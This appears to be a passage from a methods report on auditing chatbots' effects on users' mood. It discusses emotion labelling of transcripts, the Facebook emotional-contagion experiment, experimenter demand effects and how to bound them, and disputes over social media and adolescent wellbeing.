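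In August 2026 Anthropic released early results from a University of Oxford laboratory that had used Anthropic's software to study about 250,000 conversations. Users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but this doesn't show whether Claude's warmth made users more positive or the reverse.

The labels are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the published accuracy figures for the software don't cover judgments of users' emotions. A model that has to give an answer for every conversation will give one even when there is no evidence. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford questions from the results because its wording had probably produced misleading categories.

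### What people write and what they feel

A few researchers have compared people's words with how those people rated their moods. In 2019 Ethan Kross and his colleagues used experience sampling to follow the moods of Facebook users and counted the emotion words in their posts. The counts didn't match how the users said they felt, although human judges who read the posts did somewhat better. In 2020 Jessie Sun and her colleagues reported on 185 people who wore audio recorders for a week and rated their emotions four times a day. Across 1,579 observations, LIWC's positive and negative scores for their speech had no significant association with their ratings.

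These results are strong evidence against word lists, but a language model could do better. The closest test for chatbots is *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with language models and tagged their own emotions as they went, using the 20 PANAS words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read the conversations and guessed the tags.

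The models guessed poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ten of the eleven scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored 0.11. With partial credit for choosing a similar emotion, the best model reached 0.28. The models did worst when the user's mood had fallen after the conversation, averaging 0.20, compared with 0.29 when it had risen. This is a serious weakness because falls in mood are what an audit most needs to detect. The models also did worse with participants who had a mental health diagnosis.

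The test was demanding, however. Tagging was optional during the chat, and a model had to choose among words as close as "nervous" and "jittery", which is harder than judging only whether someone felt good or bad. With just eleven participants, the differences between groups may also reflect a few people's habits of expression.

A comparison between chatbot versions has a further problem, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to. A user may answer "Wonderful news!" with an exclamation mark of her own and feel nothing in particular. As a simple model, suppose that

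sentiment of the user's words = λ × mood + τ × chatbot's tone + error,

where λ and τ are the strengths of the two influences. The difference between two versions is then

λ × (difference in mood) + τ × (difference in tone).

Suppose users imitate the chatbot's tone, so that their messages' sentiment scores rise by τ = 0.1 points for each point its tone becomes more positive. If a new version's tone is half a point more positive, users' sentiment scores rise by 0.05 even if their mood stays the same. Hiding the chatbot's messages from the model that labels the users' messages doesn't help, because the imitation is in the users' own words. An auditor would need mood ratings from some users of each version to find out whether the same words go with the same feelings in both.

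### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week, in the best-known attempt to change people's emotions online and measure the result in their words. Researchers already knew that friends' posts had similar emotional content. But *Emotional Contagion in the Online Depression Community* points out that people may just choose friends who feel as they do, an explanation that random assignment could rule out.

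A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word from LIWC's list, and as negative if it contained a negative one. For one group of users, each positive post from a friend had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out when the feed loaded. Another group saw fewer negative posts. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer and his colleagues then counted the emotion words in the users' own status updates.

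| Posts reduced in the feed | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 percentage points (0.001 SD) |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 percentage points (0.02 SD) |

In a Facebook study by Kramer and his colleagues, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The effect of laboratory film clips on reported mood is more than 60 times as large, measured in standard deviations, though the two outcomes aren't really comparable. Kramer and his colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size because they add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

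Kramer and his colleagues called the result emotional contagion, but they didn't ask users how they felt. Someone who sees fewer posts about birthdays and holidays has fewer reminders to write "happy". The researchers anticipated this objection, arguing that imitation alone couldn't explain why removing negative posts increased positive words. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the smallest effects in the table. The experiment shows convincingly that what people read affects what they write, which is why a chatbot's tone is a problem for an audit that reads mood from the conversation.

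When the paper appeared in June 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' emotions without telling them. The researchers said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics rules for human research didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it had caused.

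Some ethicists, including Michelle Meyer, defended the experiment. They argued that Facebook changes its feed all the time, and that condemning companies for publishing their tests would encourage them to test in secret. The argument has some force, since a company that replaces a chatbot's personality for everyone also changes what users experience, and learns less than it would from an experiment. But it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have asked for volunteers. Phang and colleagues think users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and be included only if they opt in.

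Other researchers studied emotional contagion without manipulating anyone. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain as a natural experiment. Rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts, and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited ethical concerns about experiments like Facebook's and only observed what Twitter users saw and wrote. However, these methods also measure words rather than feelings.

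### What donated conversations reveal about depression

Volunteers can share their conversations and also answer a questionnaire. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, which has eight questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. 195 people scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

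On average, software labelled 5.7% of these people's ChatGPT conversations as being about mental health, compared with 3.1% of everyone else's. They also had more of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2%, compared with 9.7%) and used words such as "I" and "me" more often.

But the groups overlapped so much that language was a poor guide to any one person. The best model, which used LIWC scores for the user's own messages, reached an AUROC of 0.591. Given one person from each group, it would give the higher score to the one with more symptoms about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

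At its standard setting, the model would flag about 280 of the 766 people. Around 95 of those flagged would have a score of 10 or more, and the model would miss another 100 people who did. Only 34% of its flags would be correct, compared with 25% if it picked people at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the predictions are too weak for screening.

Language may still reveal mood. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks and the histories often covered many months, so much of the text came from times when a person's symptoms may have been different. The prediction models also used only word counts and topics. A current language model that read the latest two weeks in full might do better, but someone would have to test it against the users' own answers.

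### Choosing whom to ask

Transcripts can help an auditor count certain kinds of conversation and find the users who have them, but she still has to ask those users how they feel. If one user in a hundred regularly has emotional conversations, a random sample of 2,000 users will include only about 20 such people. Using labeled transcripts, she could invite 500 of them to rate their mood, along with a random sample of everyone else, and weight each group by its share of all users.

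She should choose people to invite based on their conversations from before the new version arrived. If the new version draws out more emotional language, choosing by later conversations would change who gets invited, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. She should also invite some people whose messages seem cheerful, since that is the only way to find those who feel miserable but don't write about it.

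## Participants who answer as they think they should

People asked by an auditor to rate their mood will know they are in a study, and may adjust their answers to suit it. Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist, gave the standard description of this problem in 1962. He had wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, so he asked volunteers to add up numbers on sheet after sheet of paper and tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They kept at it for hours, and many assumed he was testing their endurance.

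Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal what a study is about, including the recruitment poster, campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. A demand effect is the change these cues cause in people's answers.

### Guessing, pleasing and feeling

Suppose a student would ordinarily rate her mood at 58 out of 100 after ten minutes with a chatbot, but in a study she rates it at 62. She may have guessed that the researchers hope the chatbot cheers people up. The guess alone changes nothing, though. She must also want to help them, or at least not want to disappoint them. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, set out a model of this. Applied to mood ratings, its simplest version is

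reported mood = felt mood + (wish to please × belief).

Her belief ranges from −1 (sure that the researchers want low ratings) to +1 (sure that they want high ones). If her wish to please is worth 8 points and her belief is 0.5, she rates her mood 4 points higher than it is. If either number is zero, she reports what she feels.

Participants sometimes guess a study's hypothesis without changing their answers to fit it. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 online participants what the study was expected to find. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, they report that this changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but not how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or described their attitudes to other groups.

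The student may also really feel better because she expected to, in which case 62 is an honest answer. Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, offer a framework for genuinely felt experiences that a study's cues produce. Whether an auditor should remove this effect depends on where the expectation came from. If it came from the company's advertising, ordinary users have it too, and it is part of what using the chatbot does to them, whereas an expectation created by the study's recruitment leaflet won't be present outside the study.

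People who expect a benefit don't always report one. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a small experiment on pointing with a mouse, participants expected to do better when they believed AI was helping them, and most said they noticed some help. But their ratings after the task were no higher than without the supposed AI.

Random assignment doesn't solve the problem. It balances what people bring to a study, but they form their guesses after the coin toss, from the treatment they receive. The measured difference between two groups is therefore

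true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the comparison group.

De Quidt and colleagues give the example of a man who would privately choose to give $4 of his $10 to a stranger, whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. He may instead give $5 in one version of the experiment because he thinks it is about generosity, and nothing in the other because he thinks it is about selfishness. The researchers would then find an effect of $5 when the true effect is zero.

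### Did Velten's sentences change moods or only answers?

Mood researchers argued for years about whether participants in Velten's procedure were answering as they thought they should, because researchers using it tell people which mood to feel and then ask whether they feel it. Polivy and Doyle asked in the title of a 1980 paper whether the result was "affective changes or demand characteristics". A thesis by Walsh lists their study among about ten in which Velten's sentences shifted people's scores on checklists of mood adjectives. But checklist scores can't settle the question, because a participant trying to oblige the researcher would change them too.

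Buchwald, Strack and Coyne examined the same question in 1981. Researchers can test it by asking a separate group to answer as if the sentences had made them sad. If this group's scores match those of people who went through the procedure, the scores can be faked, though the match doesn't show that anyone faked them. Researchers can also tell people to expect the opposite mood. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* that a meta-analysis of 250 effects found that mood inductions had weaker effects when researchers used such controls or hid the purpose of the study.

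Finegan and Seligman, in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, gave people Velten's neutral statements as a kind of placebo, with instructions to feel either a good mood or a bad one. The two groups' moods didn't differ from each other or from those of people who read the neutral statements in the usual way. Only Velten's mood sentences produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility. This is good evidence that an instruction to feel sad isn't enough to produce those differences. It is weaker evidence against demand in general, because a page of gloomy sentences about oneself is a much clearer cue than a neutral statement about Utah, whatever the instructions.

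Measures that participants are unlikely to think of faking help more. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues report that in Velten's original experiment, people who had read the cheerful sentences also wrote faster and made more spontaneous remarks. Clark concluded, partly from effects like these, that the gloomy sentences produce something close to a mild natural depression.

Moulds and colleagues tested, without deceiving anyone, whether people were simply reporting the mood they thought was expected. They showed 121 people happy, sad or neutral pictures, with Mozart for the happy ones and the theme from *Schindler's List* for the sad ones. Half of the participants rated each picture as they went, and half only watched. If people were only reporting the expected mood, rating the pictures should have made no difference. The gap between the happy and sad groups was smaller among people who rated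 the pictures, so they weren't only complying. The test isn't conclusive, since someone who has already told the experimenter eight times that a picture is sad may feel less need to say so again in the mood questionnaire.

These experiments suggest that mood inductions do change how people feel, and that demand adds to the change they report. Chatbots usually have much smaller effects than Velten's sentences, so the same addition could make up most of the change an audit finds.

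### How much a hint changes

To measure demand directly, researchers tell some participants what the study is expected to show. Nicholas Coles and colleagues pooled 252 such comparisons from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. On average, participants moved towards the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that Coles and colleagues would expect a new one to fall between 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 against it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis, perhaps because some people dislike being steered. Demand can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

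De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments in which about 19,000 people played economic games, made investments or did a dull typing task. The researchers told some people that they expected participants to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The two groups' behaviour differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations. The average gap grew to 0.6 when the researchers instead told people that they would be doing them a favour by doing more, or less, than they normally would.

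De Quidt and colleagues reasonably call the effect of 0.13 standard deviations modest, but it would be a serious problem for an audit. On a 0–100 mood scale with a standard deviation of 20, it equals 2.6 points, and relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by about the same amount, 2.5 points, in the Oxford-AISI trial. These experiments also measure only the added effect of a hint. If participants have already guessed the hypothesis, a hint changes their answers little, however much their guess has affected them.

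### The same words from a human or an AI

People in a chatbot trial know whether they are talking to a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who can take a pill without knowing whether it contains the drug. Most people in a chatbot trial also have views about AI before they start.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured how much that knowledge matters. They recruited 492 students through German universities and had each spend about 15 minutes in a text exchange designed to make strangers feel close. The students answered questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and read their partner's answer after giving each of their own. There was no live partner. Real students had written some of the answers beforehand, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the others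 in the voices of invented students. A 50-second "waiting room" and random delays made the exchange seem live.

The researchers also told some of the 334 students who discussed the more personal questions that their partner was human, and told the others that it was an AI. Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness. Closeness averaged 4.17 among those who believed the partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. The partners' answers were the same under both labels, so the label must have caused the difference.

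Students who believed they were writing to an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for the others, and students who wrote less also felt less close. The belief therefore lowered closeness partly by changing how much students wrote, not only by making a cooler rating seem proper for a machine. The effect might well be larger with a live chatbot, because shorter messages would also get different replies.

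The students who believed that everyone was human felt closer to the partners whose answers PaLM 2 had written (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the paper's full title overstates the result when it adds that AI does better "only when labelled as human". There is stronger evidence that the label itself affected how close the students felt.

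Nobody knows whether labelling a partner as a chatbot or a person would shift mood ratings as much as it shifts ratings of closeness. But any trial that compares a chatbot with a human partner compares two labels as well as two conversations. If the chatbot's users feel worse, the researchers can't tell whether those users would have felt just as bad after reading the same words from a person.

### Ten minutes of chat or ten minutes of rest

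Participants are more likely to answer as they think they should when a study compares a chatbot with nothing, because they can easily guess which group should improve. In *Sharing Positive Personal Events with a Conversational Agent to Improve Immediate Mood*, Oe and Yamamoto (2026) randomly assigned 80 Japanese university students to four groups of 20. Three groups spent ten minutes telling a system based on GPT-4o mini about something good that had happened to them. One of these groups typed, and the other two spoke to an animated character, one on an ordinary laptop and the other on a 3D display. The fourth group rested quietly.

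All the students filled in the Profile of Mood States before and after the session. This questionnaire combines ratings of several feelings into a score for total mood disturbance. Disturbance fell by 10.6 points more among students who typed than in the resting group, and by 12.9 points more among those who used the laptop character. The 8.6-point difference for the depth display was just short of statistical significance.

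The chatbot's encouraging replies may have caused the improvement. But the students had also spent ten minutes thinking about a happy event, and recalling happy memories is an established way to induce a good mood. They could guess, too, that their mood was supposed to have improved, because they had just described good news to an encouraging chatbot and then got the same mood questionnaire for the second time in fifteen minutes. A student who has sat quietly for ten minutes has no such cue and may be bored.

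The results can't distinguish between these explanations. The animated characters seemed more socially present than plain text, yet mood change didn't differ significantly between the three chatbot groups. This would be expected if the recall or the demand mattered more than the chatbot's manner, but with only 20 people per group, the study could have missed sizeable differences. Oe and Yamamoto call for active control groups. For example, students could write about the same happy event on a blank page or tell it to a chatbot that only acknowledged each message.

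An easier check is to describe the procedure to other students and ask how they think they would feel. *In (visual) search for a new distraction* used this approach with two ways of controlling negative emotions. If people who only imagine the session predict a different result from the one participants report, demand is an unlikely explanation. If they predict the same result, demand is possible but not proved, because people may know what cheers them up.

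### When the chatbot asks the questions

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people give a computer a kinder evaluation when it asks about itself, as they might for a friend. In each of two studies, 30 people worked with a computer and then evaluated it on the same machine, on an identical machine or on paper. Their ratings were higher and more uniform when the computer asked about itself. The first study used text, and the second found the same result with voices.

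The computer in the text study presented facts about American culture, gave a short test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. It was not at all humanlike. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the procedure as exactly as possible with 132 people. The original comparison had 20.

| | Same computer asks | Different computer asks |
|---|---|---|
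| Original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. She adds that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been equally polite to both machines. The original result may also have been partly luck, since groups of ten often produce large differences by chance.

A desktop quiz is a poor substitute for a chatbot that has just spent 15 minutes expressing sympathy. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, and evaluated him more kindly when he asked the questions himself. No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly with a language model, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes research in which people disclosed more about themselves to more conversational survey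 chatbots, but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), however, summarises an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness wore off faster with an AI than with a human, though more slowly if the AI had a human-like avatar.

In the 250,000 conversations analyzed in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), software classified 81.5% of users as blunt and only 5.6% as polite. Many people who never say "please" to a waiter still tell him that the meal was fine, and blunt users may likewise avoid harsh answers when a chatbot asks how it did.

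An auditor could test whether users' mood ratings depend on who asks by randomly assigning both the version of the chatbot and the way of asking. Suppose users of a warm version rate their mood 4 points higher than users of a cold one when the chatbot asks, but only 1 point higher on a plain form. The other 3 points would then be due to who asked. Detecting such a difference between differences takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. For most audits, using the plain form throughout is enough.

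### Putting bounds on demand

De Quidt and colleagues' hints can do more than show that demand exists. By pushing people in both directions on purpose, an auditor can work out how much of a result demand could explain. She divides the chatbot group and the comparison group into three parts each. One part hears that the researchers expect people with these instructions to report a worse mood than they normally would, one hears that they expect a better mood, and one hears nothing. Suppose the average ratings are these:

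| Hint | Chatbot group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse mood expected | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| No hint | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| Better mood expected | 64 | 60.5 | 3.5 |

Without hints, the chatbot seems to improve mood by 3 points. To find the smallest effect consistent with the data, the auditor assumes that demand had inflated the chatbot group's ratings and depressed the comparison group's. She therefore takes the chatbot group's rating under the negative hint and the comparison group's under the positive one:

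60 − 60.5 = −0.5.

For the largest effect, she does the opposite:

64 − 58 = 6.

The negative hint lowered the chatbot group's ratings by 2 points and the positive hint raised the comparison group's by 1.5, a total of 3.5 points, which is slightly more than the effect the auditor set out to test. The true effect lies between −0.5 and 6 points, so demand alone could account for the whole apparent benefit.

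These bounds also leave out sampling error. With 500 people in each of the six parts and a standard deviation of 20, each bound has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which widens the range to roughly −3 to 8.5. The method works better when the effect is large and people respond little to hints. In de Quidt and colleagues' typing task, paying people for performance raised their effort so much that even the bounds from the "favour" wording excluded zero.

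The bounds hold only if, overall, the positive hint doesn't lower people's ratings and the negative hint doesn't raise them. Some people can respond against the hint, as long as those who go along with it outweigh them. Coles and colleagues' negative results are a reason to check this by seeing whether the ratings without a hint fall between those with a positive hint and those with a negative one, as they do in this example.

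The hints must also be at least as informative as the cues already in the study. If the chatbot has told the user three times that it hopes she feels better, one sentence saying the researchers expect her to feel worse may not cancel those cues. Participants have to believe the hints too. De Quidt and colleagues point out that people used to deception may ignore what researchers tell them, which would make the bounds too narrow.

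Finally, the method assumes that the hint changes only what people think the researchers want. This is more plausible for a typing task than for a mood rating, because someone told that she will probably feel better may really feel better. As long as such changes follow the direction of the hint, they only widen the bounds. But a user told to expect a bad mood could be pleasantly surprised and feel better than she would have without the hint, and then the bounds might not contain the true effect. The method also can't separate real changes in feeling from polite answers.

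### What an auditor can do

Comparing two versions of a chatbot easily removes most of the problem. Both groups know they are talking to an AI, and random assignment gives them similar hopes and prejudices about it. If nobody knows which version they have, the two demand effects in the formula should nearly cancel out.

These effects won't cancel out in a comparison of two versions if the versions give users different cues. A version that ends each conversation with "I'm so glad you're feeling better!" hints to users that their mood should have improved. Users may also want to be kinder about a warm version than about a curt one. The auditor can search the transcripts for remarks about the user's mood, and at the end of the study ask people what they think it was meant to find. If users of one version guess much more often than users of the other that the study was meant to show the chatbot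 makes people happier, she should treat a small difference in mood with suspicion.

Cover stories go further and give participants a false purpose for the study. In *How the Experience of Emotion is Modulated by Facial Feedback*, researchers told participants that the study measured the reaction times of facial muscles, when the aim was to have them smile or frown without thinking about emotion. Laney, Kaasa and colleagues (2007), in *The Red Herring technique*, added a second deception to attract the suspicions of participants who saw through the first.

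Participants do believe some cover stories. Kleinert and colleagues excluded only six of 359 people from the first of their two studies for doubting that the exchange was live. But a cover story can't disguise a chatbot that the participant uses every day, and, as Moulds and colleagues note, participants can infer the expected response from emotional material even when its purpose is hidden. Deception also makes later participants harder to convince, and it is hard to reconcile with an audit that is supposed to earn public trust. A vague but true description, such as a study of apps and daily life, avoids these problems.

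The auditor should publish that description, along with the advertisement and instructions, because without them outsiders can't judge how much participants could have guessed. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, looked through the method sections of two leading psychology journals and found very little about what might have shaped participants' expectations.

Researchers can also measure choices that require participants to give up money, time or effort, since people may be less willing to do that to please a researcher than to move a slider. Kleinert and colleagues had students play a game in which they could entrust real money to their partner, but it proved useless as a measure of closeness because 47% of them handed over the maximum. Requiring effort doesn't eliminate the wish to please either. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter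 was worth as much to participants in their typing task as a 20% increase in pay.

Choices that require people to give something up, such as the one in the Oxford-AISI trial's goodbye task, can show that they are attached to a chatbot and aren't just saying so to be polite. But a user may give up money or time for another conversation because she enjoys it, is lonely or feels worse when she stops, so the auditor still has to ask about her mood.

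## Why studies of social media and wellbeing disagree

Researchers can disagree even when people answer surveys honestly. Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether social media makes teenagers unhappy, and the two sides have often analysed the same surveys. Researchers now run similar studies on chatbots, so an auditor should expect the same arguments.

### Six hundred million ways to analyse a survey

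In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues linked teenagers' screen use to depressive symptoms in large American surveys. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski responded in 2019 by analyzing two American surveys and a British one, covering 355,358 adolescents. They used specification-curve analysis, in which researchers run every analysis they could defend and report the full range of results. Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency* explains the method.

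The researchers begin by listing the choices they could make in the analysis. The American Youth Risk Behavior Survey had five questions about sadness and suicide. A researcher can use one or more of them, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 measures of wellbeing. There are also three measures of technology use (television, electronic devices, or the average of the two), two ways of scoring the answers, and a choice of whether to include control variables. That makes 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 specifications. The British Millennium Cohort Study had 24 questions for adolescents and 25 for their caregivers, and similar arithmetic gives 603,979,752 specifications. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of them.

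Each specification is a regression that produces a coefficient, β, which is the difference in wellbeing, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more technology use. The curve plots these coefficients from most negative to most positive. A chart underneath shows which choices led to each result, and the median coefficient summarizes them.

To test whether chance could explain the curve, Orben and Przybylski subtracted the estimated link from the adolescents' wellbeing scores, so that no link remained. They then drew 500 random samples from the altered data and built a new curve from each. None of these curves had a median as large as the original's.

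| Specifications | Median β |
|---|---|
| American survey, all | −0.035 |
| American survey, electronic devices only | −0.071 |
| American survey, television only | −0.012 |
| British survey, all | −0.032 |
| British survey, without controls | −0.068 |
| British survey, with controls | −0.005 |
| British survey, adolescents' own answers | −0.046 |
| British survey, caregivers' answers | about 0 |

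The link was therefore real but small, explaining at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. For comparison, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other things the surveys asked about. In the American survey, the median link with wellbeing was −0.049 for the average of the technology measures, −0.042 for eating potatoes and −0.212 for being bullied. In the British one, wearing glasses had a more negative link with wellbeing than technology did. They concluded that the effects were too small to justify changing policy.

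### Which controls belong in the analysis

In 2022 Twenge, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reproduced these results, then changed the analysis. They separated social media from television and girls from boys, dropped some of the controls, and stopped questionnaires with many subscales from outweighing the others. Among girls, the median link between social media use and mental health was then between −0.11 and −0.24, stronger than the link with binge drinking or hard drug use.

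The choice of controls is the hardest part of this dispute to resolve. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), a reply to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, objected to controls such as closeness to parents, which may itself be a result of screen time. Suppose that heavy use lowers a girl's wellbeing by 10 points, 6 of them because she and her parents quarrel about it. An analysis that controls for closeness to parents will show only the other 4. But if the bad relationship came first, and made her both use her phone more and feel worse, an analysis without that control will wrongly attribute the relationship's effect to the phone. The survey measured everything at the same time, so its data can't distinguish between these two cases.

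Another control, attitudes to school, is easier to judge because its measure included a question about how often the adolescent felt unhappy there. Using it meant controlling for part of the outcome.

Semken and Rossell (2022) made nearly the opposite criticism in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, arguing that the median estimate gives analyses without controls the same weight as analyses with them. They simulated data in which technology had no link with the outcome after controlling for the one relevant variable. The regression coefficient was about 0 with the control and about 1 without it, so the median was about 0.5. This false result was statistically significant under the usual test in all 100 simulations.

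However, their simulation generates the control variable from technology use. If the control stands for something that technology causes, such as family quarrels, the correct overall effect is 1, and 0 is misleading. Which estimate is right depends on what causes what, so neither taking a median nor weighting the specifications more cleverly can settle it.

### Averages that cancel out

When Semken and Rossell analysed each outcome in the British survey separately, they found links in opposite directions. Compared with adolescents who didn't use social media, those who used it for seven or more hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, but their caregivers had only 0.49 times the odds of reporting serious difficulties. Averaging the two results gives a link close to zero, even though heavy use was associated with both outcomes.

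Caregivers may not notice how their children feel, or gloomy adolescents may both rate their mood lower and overestimate their screen time, which would link the two in the adolescents' answers but not in the caregivers'. An audit that combined users' mood ratings with their partners' impressions, for example, would have the same difficulty and should report each source separately.

The way researchers express a link also affects how large it seems. In the American survey, Semken and Rossell found that adolescents who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with non-users. If 15% of non-users had such thoughts, 25% of the heaviest users would have them. Orben and Przybylski's median for devices in the same survey, −0.071, corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation in wellbeing. The results differ partly because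 the outcomes aren't identical, but mainly because the odds ratio compares the heaviest users with non-users, while the share of variation covers the whole sample.

### Hours of use that people remember

Nearly all of these studies asked adolescents how much time they spent on screens. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use, most of them about phones. The correlation between the two was only 0.38. In 49 comparisons of average use, the self-reported average was within 5% of the logged one in three cases, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even less with logged use, at 0.25.

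If the errors in self-reports are random, they hide real links. A true correlation of −0.10 between logged use and wellbeing would shrink to about −0.04 (−0.10 × 0.38), which is close to the medians that Orben and Przybylski found. But errors that depend on mood can create a link where none exists. Suppose two girls each spend two hours a day on Instagram. The one who feels guilty and low reports three hours, and the cheerful one reports an hour and a half. A survey of girls like these would link Instagram use to low mood, even though they all used it equally.

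Time diaries, in which people record what they did on a given day, are a compromise. Orben and Przybylski found that in one Irish dataset the diaries agreed poorly with general questions about screen time, with a correlation of 0.18. Twenge and colleagues replied that the two measures covered different activities, and that the correlation was 0.33 for weekday gaming only. Their correction is fair, but a correlation of 0.33 is still low.

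Phone logs can also be wrong, because a phone may keep playing videos after its user has left the room, and people may use a second device. Logs also don't show what the person was doing. Chatbot companies already record when each user sends each message, so researchers who rely on users' memory are giving up much better data.

### Which came first

*Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a post on Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, contrasts two explanations for why heavy social media users are unhappier. Haidt argues that heavy use leads to later depression and anxiety, especially in girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who are already struggling use social media more, or use it differently.

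A survey taken once can't distinguish these, however many people answer it. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) analysed answers from more than 270,000 15- and 16-year-olds in 47 countries, but the survey measured social media use and life satisfaction at the same time.

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can fit a cross-lagged model, which has two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

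later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness.

If b is positive, people who use the technology more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonely people increase their use. A better version of the model first removes each person's usual levels of use and loneliness, much like person-mean centring in experience sampling. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this version to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over, surveyed four times over about a decade. More social internet use preceded slightly lower loneliness (β = −0.07), and there was no sign that loneliness changed people's later use.

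This result is compatible with Haidt's argument, which is about teenagers. It also doesn't prove that the internet helped. A man who retires may take up video calls and join a walking club in the same year, and the model's estimate of the effect of the calls would include the effect of the club.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers choose at random who leaves. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users, asked how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts, and randomly chose some to deactivate them for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing,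 by about 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index. Their mood, measured by short daily text messages, also improved, but not significantly.

Some of the same researchers ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. According to Northeastern University, nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users took part. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

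*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses whether the effect of leaving Facebook is large or small. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations, which means the average person who left felt better than about 52% of those who had gone back. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, the difference would be 1.2 points.

Even this small effect may not be entirely due to Facebook. Participants knew whether they had left and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The gentle hints described in the previous section had an effect about twice as large. The control group also left for a week, so both groups had a similar experience at the start. This may have reduced the problem, but the people who stayed away for six weeks probably still expected more from leaving.

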